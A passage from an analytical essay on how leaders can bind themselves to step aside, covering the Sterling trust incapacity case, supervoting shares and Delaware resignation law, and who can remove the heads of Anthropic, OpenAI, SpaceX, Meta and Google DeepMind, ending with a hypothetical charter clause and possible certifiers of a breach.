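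6. On 11 June she asked the probate court, which handles trusts and estates, to confirm his removal and the sale.

The judge heard evidence over eight days in July. Sterling's expert argued that the doctors should have told Sterling what the examinations were for. The judge found no such duty, and thought a warning might have made Sterling tense and affected the results. Foster Garvey's *Hoops Fans Get a Lesson in Trusts* reports that Sterling's lawyers also tried and failed to keep the doctors' evidence out on grounds of medical privacy. The judge ruled that Rochelle had properly removed Sterling and could sell the team by herself.

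The revocation was harder to deal with because the clause took away Sterling's powers as a trustee, but he claimed to be revoking the trust as one of its creators, which the clause did not clearly prevent. The judge avoided this problem by relying on a law that lets trustees keep the powers they need to wind up a trust after it ends, and held that these included selling the Clippers.

The judge also used a provision that lets a sale go ahead during an appeal if delay threatens serious loss. The next best offer was $400 million lower, and the NBA might have auctioned the team. Ballmer bought it on 12 August. When the Court of Appeal ruled in Rochelle's favour in November 2015, it noted that it could not have undone the sale anyway. By then Sterling said he had withdrawn his revocation and later reinstated it, and the judges saw no need to decide what effect this had.

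The clause worked well in that it set an exact test for incapacity and barred relatives from certifying it. Rochelle was already a trustee, so nobody had to find a successor. But without an urgent sale, she might have had much more trouble, and Sterling might have recovered a share of the team a few months later. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that his revocation of the trust was valid, and a trust that is winding up must eventually hand its property to whoever is entitled to it. Any similar clause should state what happens to the power to revoke once doctors have certified incapacity.

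Platzer examined Sterling three days before Sterling signed the letter authorizing the sale, and nobody seems to have objected to his signature then. The doctors' findings became important when he opposed the sale. The judge rejected his claim that Rochelle had a secret plan to remove him, and the medical evidence was strong. Even so, people have little reason to question the capacity of someone who agrees with them, so they are likely to invoke an incapacity clause during a dispute about something else.

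### Fights over who judges capacity

The media owner Sumner Redstone had also planned for his incapacity, but his case led to a fight over who was entitled to decide whether he was incapacitated. He controlled about 80% of the votes in both Viacom and CBS through a family company, and a trust was to take over that control when he died or became incapacitated. In May 2016, when he was 92, Redstone removed two of the trustees, including Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman. The two men sued in Massachusetts, saying that Redstone was no longer capable of making such a decision and that his daughter, Shari, was manipulating him. His lawyers said he knew what he wanted.

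That month, in a separate case over who should make Redstone's medical decisions, a California judge dismissed a former companion's challenge to his capacity after seeing his recorded testimony. The two sides in the trust dispute settled in August and Dauman left Viacom, so no court decided whether Redstone had been fit to remove the trustees.

Dauman would have kept his influence if Redstone was incapacitated and lost it if he was not. Shari Redstone had the opposite interest. Sterling's trust avoided some of this conflict of interest by using outside doctors, but they cannot help much if the leader can dismiss the people who would take over before anyone calls the doctors in. A president could try the same thing by dismissing his department heads.

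Sterling could perhaps have delayed matters by refusing to be examined. A trust in a more recent California case, *Herren v. George S.*, addressed this by treating a trustee who would not cooperate with an examination as having resigned. It also let anyone found incapacitated ask a court to decide. These terms worked badly for the man who signed the trust, although they look like a sensible balance.

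According to *When Capacity Becomes a Catch-22* (Scharre, Busch and Lamping, 2026), George's daughter Susannah obtained letters saying that he lacked capacity and replaced him as trustee in 2023. The following year he asked for a lawyer, and his other daughter introduced him to Herren. Herren met him alone, judged that he understood the matter, and agreed to help him challenge the finding. Susannah then obtained a restraining order against Herren for financial elder abuse, partly because Herren had got him to sign an agreement to pay her. The court heard nothing from George. In 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the order without requiring a ruling on whether he had capacity.

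The article argues that the case traps people in George's position, because they need a lawyer to prove their capacity, and a lawyer may now be afraid to act for them until they have proved it. The courts had reason for concern, because George had a dementia diagnosis and they found him vulnerable to pressure. A leader who signs an incapacity clause could reduce the problem by naming a lawyer in the document while he is well and setting aside money for the fee. This also protects his successors, who will find it harder to persuade anyone that they removed him fairly if they have silenced him.

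### When supervoting shares lose their extra votes

Many founders control their companies through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns 15% of the company has about 64% of the votes, and keeps a majority as long as he owns more than one-eleventh of the shares. If his shares became ordinary ones, he would have 15% of the votes.

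Some company charters automatically convert a founder's shares into shares with fewer votes after certain events. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, described such a clause in the prospectus for its 2017 flotation. Its founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, held shares with ten votes each. A founder's shares would convert into one-vote shares nine months after his death, or once he had disposed of more than about 70% of them.

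The clause did not convert a founder's shares if he left, became incapacitated or committed misconduct. The prospectus warned investors that Spiegel and Murphy would keep their voting power even if the company ended their employment. The founders had signed a separate agreement that if one of them died or became disabled, the other would vote his shares, so one founder's illness could leave the other in sole control.

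Some charters, such as Zoom's, also cover a founder's incapacity and departure. But a departure clause helps only if someone can force the founder out, and a founder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who try. He may also be able to remove the clause beforehand, since changing a Delaware charter normally requires the approval of the board and a majority of the voting power, and he might control both.

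Other investors have little power to add such clauses once the company is public. According to Westcott, in 2026 New York City's pension funds asked several companies to end their supervoting rights within seven years. The proposal won 6.6% of the vote at Airbnb. That figure probably understates the support among ordinary investors, because the holders of supervoting shares vote on these proposals too. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require companies to publish separate results for each class of shares, which would show how far the two groups disagree.

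### Resigning from a board one controls

A founder with most of the votes gives up very little by signing a conditional resignation letter. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law clearly lets him make the resignation irrevocable only if it depends on losing a vote. If he holds 64% of the votes, he will win a majority unless he votes against himself or doesn't vote. If the resignation depends on any other condition, he can probably withdraw it when he expects that condition to be met.

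Suppose a founder who holds a majority of the votes forgets to withdraw his resignation, or is too proud to, and it takes effect. By default, the remaining directors choose who fills his seat. If he resigned with effect from a future date, he can take part in that choice, under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces. The directors could reappoint him the next morning. They will know that a majority holder can normally remove any of them without giving a reason, so if they refused, he could replace them with people who would reappoint him.

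A staggered board would slow the founder down. Only some of the directors, often a third, face election each year, and Delaware law lets stockholders remove the others only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. The founder might therefore need two annual meetings to regain a majority. That delay could help if the danger was brief, such as a manic episode or a single reckless decision, but he would still regain control eventually.

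In the earlier model of refusing to go, the chance of enforcement here is close to zero, because the founder can remove the people who would have to enforce his promise. To make the promise believable, he would have to give up votes as well as the seat. A charter clause could convert his shares on the same trigger as the resignation, or he could put the shares in a trust whose other trustees take over the voting, as Rochelle Sterling took over the power to sell the Clippers.

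He would have to agree to this while he was still in control, because nobody could force it on him later. In 2026, Nike left one of the pension funds' proposals off its ballot on the ground that the company could not carry it out, since the main holder of its supervoting shares would not consent.

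## What AI laboratory chiefs have promised and who can remove them

A founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can resign and then reinstate himself. Mark Zuckerberg has that power at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could in principle be dismissed against their will, but OpenAI reversed one such dismissal after only five days.

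### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most elaborate arrangement of the five. It described the arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It filed the statement on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. The shares began trading on 19 November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

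Two shares with no right to profits carry most of the power at Anthropic. The single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' votes normally determine who gets the other three seats, so public investors cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

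Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore control the whole 50.1%. The Amodeis need two other founders to vote with them. If there is no majority among the founders, the 50.1% is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so this rule matters mainly if someone abstains or leaves.

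Selling or donating shares hardly affects a founder's vote. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and Lichtenberg says that a founder could give away 98% and keep their say. To vote, a founder must have the status of "continuing founder". *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it began and whom the company often calls a co-founder, does not have that status and so has no vote. Each of the seven can also name successors in a confidential ranked list, but these lists do not oblige anyone to step aside.

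The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. If only three were left, two of them, such as the Amodeis, could presumably control 50.1% of the votes.

### How the trust could dismiss Amodei

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes. The filing also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to work through the board.

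If the trustees concluded that Amodei had to go, they could ask the four directors they elect to vote him out, and replace any director who refused with someone more willing. Four votes out of seven are enough even if both Amodeis and the remaining director oppose them, and the board could then hire a new chief executive. The trustees therefore have more power over Amodei than Keating ever had over Hawke. They don't need a doctor or a court, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's four seats.

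However, the trust has to fill its seats to use this power, and it has been slow to do so. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could not have used a casting vote to save his own job. But a 3–3 vote would not have dismissed him, so the trust's directors would have needed him to abstain. One of the five trustee positions was also vacant in late October.

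The trustees might also hesitate. According to the filing, they are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in place in October were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That may be fair, but it matters less here than for most purposes, because trustees do not need to understand how a model works to judge whether a chief executive lied to them. They would need technical help if he were accused of releasing a dangerous system and said that it was safe.

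The larger gap is that nobody has written down the conditions under which Amodei would be dismissed. The trustees may act for any reason or none, which lets them respond to something no one predicted. But Amodei has accepted a risk of dismissal without promising to resign under any particular condition. If the trustees did act, they could not cite an agreed condition when he, his co-founders and the staff asked what he had done wrong.

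KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates Anthropic's directors, and that the company is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules that lets this committee include people who are not independent. Her seat gives the founders some influence over who reaches the board, though the trust can still elect anyone it chooses to its own seats.

### Who can change the trust

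Dismissing Amodei would achieve little if his supporters could then abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an essay by Anthropic's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust's first design. It presents the trust as the company's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. But it also says that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers. A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cited this and argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

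The critics could not check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. The agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, when loops reviewed the company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate let shareholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so any way of overriding the trust had to be in the agreement.

The listing also brought in employees other than the co-founders, who receive Class E shares that vote only on certain limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. That is better than letting the founders do it alone, since a chief executive who had plainly abandoned the company's purpose might lose the support of employees who joined because of it, and of at least some of the founders.

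Still, I think this is the weakest point in the design. If the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive, they would anger the staff, who would make up half of the coalition that could take away the trust's powers. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

The trust will gain power as the founders leave. Its share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL reports that the board then becomes staggered. These provisions may protect the company well in twenty years. For now they fit Seip's remark about politicians, because the trust will have the most control over chief executives who did not set it up.

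### Musk, Zuckerberg and the head of Google DeepMind

SpaceX's prospectus says that only holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk, and he controls the votes of those shares. This is the opposite of a commitment to step aside, because it binds everyone else to keep him, whatever he does and however ill he becomes, for as long as he holds enough of the stock.

Musk used the clause to make sure that he could stay, and judged only as self-protection, it is much better drafted than most of the step-aside commitments in the earlier cases. It is public, it leaves nothing for a certifier to decide, and nobody can revoke it without his agreement. SpaceX still raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, then the largest offering on record, and The Tech Portal gives an opening price of $150 against an offer price of $135. So lawyers can write a firm clause about who may remove a chief executive,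 and the public will buy shares subject to it.

Zuckerberg, who was still Meta's chief executive in September 2026, is in much the same position. Meta's board can formally dismiss him, but his supervoting shares give him a majority of the votes, so he could replace the directors who did it. In 2019 he told employees that without voting control he would have been fired at several points in the company's history. His defenders could reply that he would have been fired for refusing to sell to Yahoo in 2006, a decision that turned out extremely well for shareholders. That is a good argument for protecting a founder from impatient investors, but his shares would also protect him from dismissal if he were delirious.

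Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in 2023 and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge. Google's parent company, Alphabet, wholly owns the laboratory. Alphabet's chief executive can replace Hassabis as he would any other senior manager, so Hassabis is the easiest of the five laboratory chiefs to remove.

Alphabet could quickly remove the head of DeepMind if he misused his position. But he would also lose his job if Alphabet's own leaders wanted to do something reckless and he refused, so Alphabet's power to remove him does not make DeepMind the safest of the five laboratories. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes between them. A step-aside commitment at Google would therefore have to involve people well above the laboratory.

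### Altman's dismissal and return

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Bloomberg interviewer that no one person should be trusted with the technology. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important."

Altman was right about the law, because the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and he had no block of shares that would let him outvote them. Fortune (2026) compares this with the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent board could defy its owner, Unilever, and was hard to remove. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told the magazine that he had assumed nobody would copy that arrangement.

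Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her late on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. By the following Wednesday Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

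Accounts differ on why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Fortune says the board reportedly acted partly over safety. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review denied this and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. The summary deserves some caution because Altman was running the company again when it was published, but the directors' announcement of the dismissal had not mentioned safety.

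Altman's claim that the board could fire him was true for about five days. The directors used their legal power to dismiss him, and he did not sue or refuse to leave. But they could not make the staff work for anyone else, and without staff the board would have controlled very little. Many employees also stood to lose money, because his departure endangered a deal in which they hoped to sell shares at a high price.

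In the earlier model of a leader refusing to go, p was the chance that someone enforces the promise to step aside. That chance was high at OpenAI, because the board had already removed Altman, but he returned. For a company, p must be the chance that someone removes the leader and he stays removed. By that measure, Altman was probably safer than his lack of shares suggested.

The directors made it easy for Altman to return. They told Microsoft only minutes before firing him, had no lasting successor ready, and gave the staff no evidence to weigh. If Altman had signed a document listing the conduct that would end his tenure, the board could have pointed to it, and some employees might have accepted the decision. I am not sure that would have been enough, because employees who stood to lose a lot of money could still have found reasons to doubt the document.

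Before November 2023, Altman had said that other people had the power to dismiss him, but he had never committed to leaving without resistance or staying away. His dismissal that month therefore did not test a step-aside commitment.

### OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

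OpenAI's foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, because it chooses the whole board of OpenAI Group and no founders' share competes with it. But at the time of the reorganization almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors could have replaced the Group's directors only by voting out mostly themselves. The reorganization also did not reduce the influence of the staff and investors who brought Altman back.

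| Company | Who can formally dismiss the chief | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board; the trust elects four of seven directors | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Holders of Class B shares | Musk controls their votes |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| OpenAI | The board; the foundation appoints all of it | Overlapping boards; staff and investors undid the 2023 dismissal |
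| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | None to speak of |

In February 2026 Altman said that he would hand OpenAI over to an AI system. This is the closest any of the five chiefs has come to promising to leave, but it is very loose. He presumably meant once a system could run the company well. That leaves open who decides when a system is good enough, and Altman would have a large say. The successor would also be an OpenAI product, trained by his own staff.

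Delaware law also limits the plan. Its section on directors, which allows irrevocable resignations after a lost vote, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system could at most do the chief executive's work under a human board.

By November 2026 Altman was talking about keeping humans in charge. This is compatible with having an AI chief executive, since a human board might supervise it and dismiss it if necessary. But Altman's promise is less specific than Hawke's, which named a successor, and it is difficult to say what Altman would now have to do to keep it.

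### Two companies' promises to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised, as companies, to hold back in certain circumstances. In the *OpenAI Charter* of 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. OpenAI was concerned that a race in the final stages might leave no time for precautions. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

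This is an unusually generous promise for a company, and the suggested trigger is more precise than Paul VI's "sufficiently exercising". But OpenAI itself would decide whether a competitor was close to success, shared its values and was careful enough, and it could avoid helping by doubting any one of these. Executives who have spent years competing with another laboratory will rarely think that it is more careful than their own. The rival would also have to want the help. OpenAI has never announced that the clause applies to anyone.

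OpenAI did accept outside verification of a related question in its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft. An independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence. Microsoft had reason to insist on this because some of its commercial rights depended on the answer. The rival described in OpenAI's Charter has no contract through which to demand a similar check.

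Anthropic made a promise about its own models in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy matched safety measures to levels of danger, and said that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company, describes Ulysses at the mast as the policy's governing metaphor. It also cites a long-standing critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

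The comparison with Ulysses was too flattering to Anthropic, which wrote the policy, ran the tests and could amend the text, whereas Ulysses relied on his crew to keep him tied. Another critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, criticizes the company for never clearly setting out how it would decide to halt.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and everybody is worse off.

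That argument may well be correct, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic also had rivals. Critics concluded that Anthropic had kept the pledge only while it had little to lose by doing so. The figures are consistent with that view. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the first policy and about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November 2026. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, of which The Tech Portal says nearly $70 billion falls due within a year. The gain from carrying on had become enormous, and no outsider could enforce the pledge or impose a penalty. The earlier model predicts that a promise will fail under these conditions.

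Anthropic's leaders may have honestly changed their minds as competition became fiercer, but the revised policy can't show whether they did, because they could have written the same document out of convenience. Anthropic did revise the policy openly, before any public finding that the trigger had been met, whereas a more cynical company might have kept the pledge and quietly reinterpreted it to avoid acting on it. Still, a pledge does little to bind a company that can delete it when the condition looks likely to be met.

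In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and under human control (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

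Amodei's statement seems to conflict with the prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The two statements are compatible if Amodei only meant that he might delay a particular model by some months. If he meant that Anthropic would stop while others went ahead, he was restoring a pledge that his company had dropped nine months earlier.

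The filing makes a pause somewhat easier to defend if a shareholder sues. According to NDTV Profit, it warns investors that the company's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. But nothing obliges Anthropic to pause. Amodei's promise specifies neither a test that a model might fail nor anyone outside the company to judge whether it has failed, so it would be hard to prove that he had broken it.

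### Whether any chief has signed

None of the five chiefs is publicly known to have signed a personal step-aside commitment. One may have done so privately, as Cheney and Francis did. The Anthropic founders' lists of successors are also confidential. A secret letter could help if a chief executive fell into a coma and the right person knew where to find it, but it could not reassure anyone else in the meantime.

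Even without loopholes, the companies' promises would not have required their leaders to step aside. If Anthropic had paused its training under the 2023 policy, Amodei would still have been chief executive and would have had a large part in deciding when to resume. If OpenAI had stopped competing to help a rival, Altman would have negotiated the terms.

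## Whether AI laboratory chiefs could bind themselves in advance

No AI laboratory chief is known to have signed a personal commitment to step aside, so this section uses an invented example. Suppose Margaret Dunn founded an AI company, incorporated it in Delaware and still runs it as chief executive and director. The company is worth $1 trillion. Like the founder in the earlier example of supervoting shares, she owns 15% of it and has about 64% of the votes. She sincerely wants to lose control if she becomes too ill to run the company or starts evading its safety rules.

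Dunn could publicly promise to step aside under stated conditions, leave a signed conditional resignation with an outside trustee, or have the company's charter strip her shares of their extra votes if the conditions are met. Only the charter clause has much chance of binding her, and she would have to close several loopholes in it first.

### A pledge, a letter and a charter clause

Nobody could use a public pledge to force Dunn out of her job. She would be making it to the public and getting nothing in return, so a court would be unlikely to treat it as a contract. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission might punish AI companies that break public promises. But the commission mainly polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, so a case would more likely end with an order about the company's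 claims than with a new chief executive. Investors could sue if the pledge had misled them, but they would mostly seek money. Dunn could also replace the pledge with a weaker one, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

A pledge is still worth making carefully. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends that companies announce good plans publicly, because they are then more likely to carry them out and other companies are more likely to copy them. It also recommends tying commitments to specific warning signs and distinguishing them from explanations of what a company expects to do.

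The letter would give other people something to enforce. In it, Dunn would resign as both director and chief executive, effective the day a certifier confirms the trigger. The trustee would hold the original and the company a copy. If she stayed on after the trustee delivered the original, a stockholder could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, to rule on whether she had validly resigned.

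But she could probably withdraw her resignation letter before it took effect, because section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law expressly allows irrevocable resignations only when the trigger is a lost reelection vote. If she had promised the trustee not to withdraw it, it is unclear whether a Delaware court would do more than award damages, and the trustee's loss would be hard to identify. Even if the letter took effect, she could use her 64% of the votes to elect directors who would rehire her.

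The charter clause would cut her shares to one vote each when the certifier confirmed the trigger. She would then have 15% of the votes and could no longer replace the board at will. The clause would not dismiss her, so she would need to sign the letter as well.

Delaware law is fairly permissive about such clauses. A share's voting power can depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by a named person or body, if the charter clearly states how those facts affect it. At the next election the company would count Dunn's shares differently, and any stockholder could sue if it didn't.

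Before the trigger, though, she could vote to delete the clause. To stop her, the charter would have to require separate approval from the holders of ordinary shares. That protection should expressly cover mergers and a move to another state, because she could otherwise merge the company into a new one whose charter lacked the clause. Delaware courts tend to read special voting rights narrowly, so a general phrase about "changes" might not be enough.

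A laboratory chief could put her shares in an irrevocable trust whose trustees would vote them once the stated conditions were met. She would have to give up the power to revoke the trust, which had been left in place in the Sterling case. Giving the trustee a proxy, meaning authority to vote shares that she still owns, is less secure, though it looks simpler. In Delaware a stockholder can revoke even a proxy labelled irrevocable unless its holder has a sufficient legal interest in the shares or the company. A trustee who is trusted because he has no stake in the company may lack such an interest.

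It is also unclear how closely a court would review the certifier's decision. If Dunn said the certifier had the facts wrong, a judge might hear all the evidence again, or might ask only whether the certifier had acted honestly and followed the agreed procedure. The charter should specify which standard applies and who controls the votes during the case. A similar question, who holds presidential power during the Twenty-Fifth Amendment's four-day period, caused years of confusion.

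### Incapacity or evading the rules

For medical incapacity, Dunn could copy most of the Sterling trust's test and apply it to the decisions her job requires. The two doctors would judge her present condition, so they could see the evidence for themselves and re-examine her a week later. She could dispute their finding, as Sterling did, but she would not be defending herself against an accusation.

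Misconduct is much harder to certify. Suppose the company requires anyone who uses an unreleased model to log the session and get a second person's approval. An engineer reports that Dunn told him to set up a copy of such a model for her with logging switched off. The certifier would have to establish several things before anyone could strip Dunn of her votes.

1. The rule was in force that day and applied to the chief executive.
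2. Dunn gave the order or used the copy.
3. She meant to avoid the check and was not, for example, dealing with an emergency in which the logging system had failed.
4. Nobody with the necessary authority had granted an exception.

The last point could defeat the case, because Dunn may well be the person with authority to grant exceptions. She might also have rewritten the rule a week earlier. The charter should therefore refer to a dated copy of the rules kept by the certifier, and changes should not count for this purpose until the certifier has had them for some months. Even then, much of the evidence would be on computers she controls or in the memories of people she pays.

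Experts can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own line even when they have good access and nobody is hiding anything. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra read that assessment and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed another of its thresholds, for "dramatic acceleration".

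These judgments concerned how much AI was speeding up research, not whether a chief executive had cheated, and nobody stood to lose a job over them. If a finding had threatened Amodei's position, lawyers would have spent months arguing over the word "plausible". Dunn's clause would need a standard of proof. If the certifier only had to find a breach plausible, Dunn could lose control because of a misunderstanding, but proof beyond reasonable doubt might be impossible to get against someone who can delete logs.

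A narrow trigger such as "ordered someone to disable the logging on an unreleased model" would leave much less to argue about than "evaded the safety rules". It would miss a chief who misused the models in some other way, but a clause that covered everything would probably be too easy for her lawyers to dispute.

### Who could certify a breach

Two promises made in September 2026 have produced new candidates for the job. Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of its own risk teams, and Altman quickly promised to do the same at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Later that month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord under which each company should have an external auditor or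 evaluator and an independent board committee.

| Certifier | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Company records they need for their duties | The chief executive's dismissal, but not the loss of her votes |
| Independent trust | Whatever the trust agreement entitles it to see | Whatever the charter or agreement provides, including the loss of votes |
| Court of Chancery | Evidence from both sides, including documents and testimony it compels | Binding rulings on who holds office and how shares may vote |
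| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic, most of what its internal risk teams see | Nothing, but they can publish findings |
| Auditors under the accord | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Nothing, but they report to a board committee |

Directors could act quickly, but Dunn could replace them before they reached a finding. A court has the strongest powers, and she could not dismiss the judge. But it would not start an inquiry by itself, and the engineer might not be able to bring a case. Delaware's existing procedure lets a court remove a director only if she has already been convicted of a felony connected with her duties or been judged disloyal to the company. The judge must also find that she acted in bad faith and that removing her is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. By the time anyone had met those conditions, the danger might well have passed or the damage might be done.

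Embedded evaluators are the outsiders most likely to notice something wrong. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

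The six still cannot see customer data, the models' architecture or legally privileged material. The limit on privileged material could matter a great deal in a case like Dunn's. Once a company suspects its chief executive, its lawyers usually take over the investigation, and much of what they write is privileged. So the evaluators might notice the missing logs but be unable to follow the case just as it became serious.

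Redactions would also cause trouble. METR stated its main conclusions freely in its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the assessment harder to check. He says that it was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, and defends the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to keep evidence from the public. But if Dunn is going to lose control of her company because of a finding, she and a judge need to see the evidence for it, so the clause should require the full version to go to the court under seal.

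The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This helps, but a company may still pick agreeable evaluators. Giving evaluators the power to remove the chief could make things worse, because managers would have a reason to show them less. They would probably be more useful reporting what they find than deciding whether the chief must step aside.

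The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no qualifications or standards of independence for its auditors, does not require companies to publish their reports and carries no penalties. The board committee is supposed to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, but nothing obliges it to take any particular action on a chief executive. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

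Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, go further, proposing that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. That would at least guarantee an auditor someone to report to. But at Dunn's company, Dunn would elect the committee's members, as she would the rest of the board, unless the charter gave those seats to the ordinary shareholders.

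Dividing the task is probably the most workable arrangement for her. Evaluators and auditors would pass evidence to a small panel appointed by an independent trust. If the panel certified a breach, nobody could use her extra votes for 30 days while the Court of Chancery heard any challenge, assuming the court agreed to move that fast. For incapacity, the panel would only have to check that two qualified doctors had signed.

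### What a very large prize does to the promise

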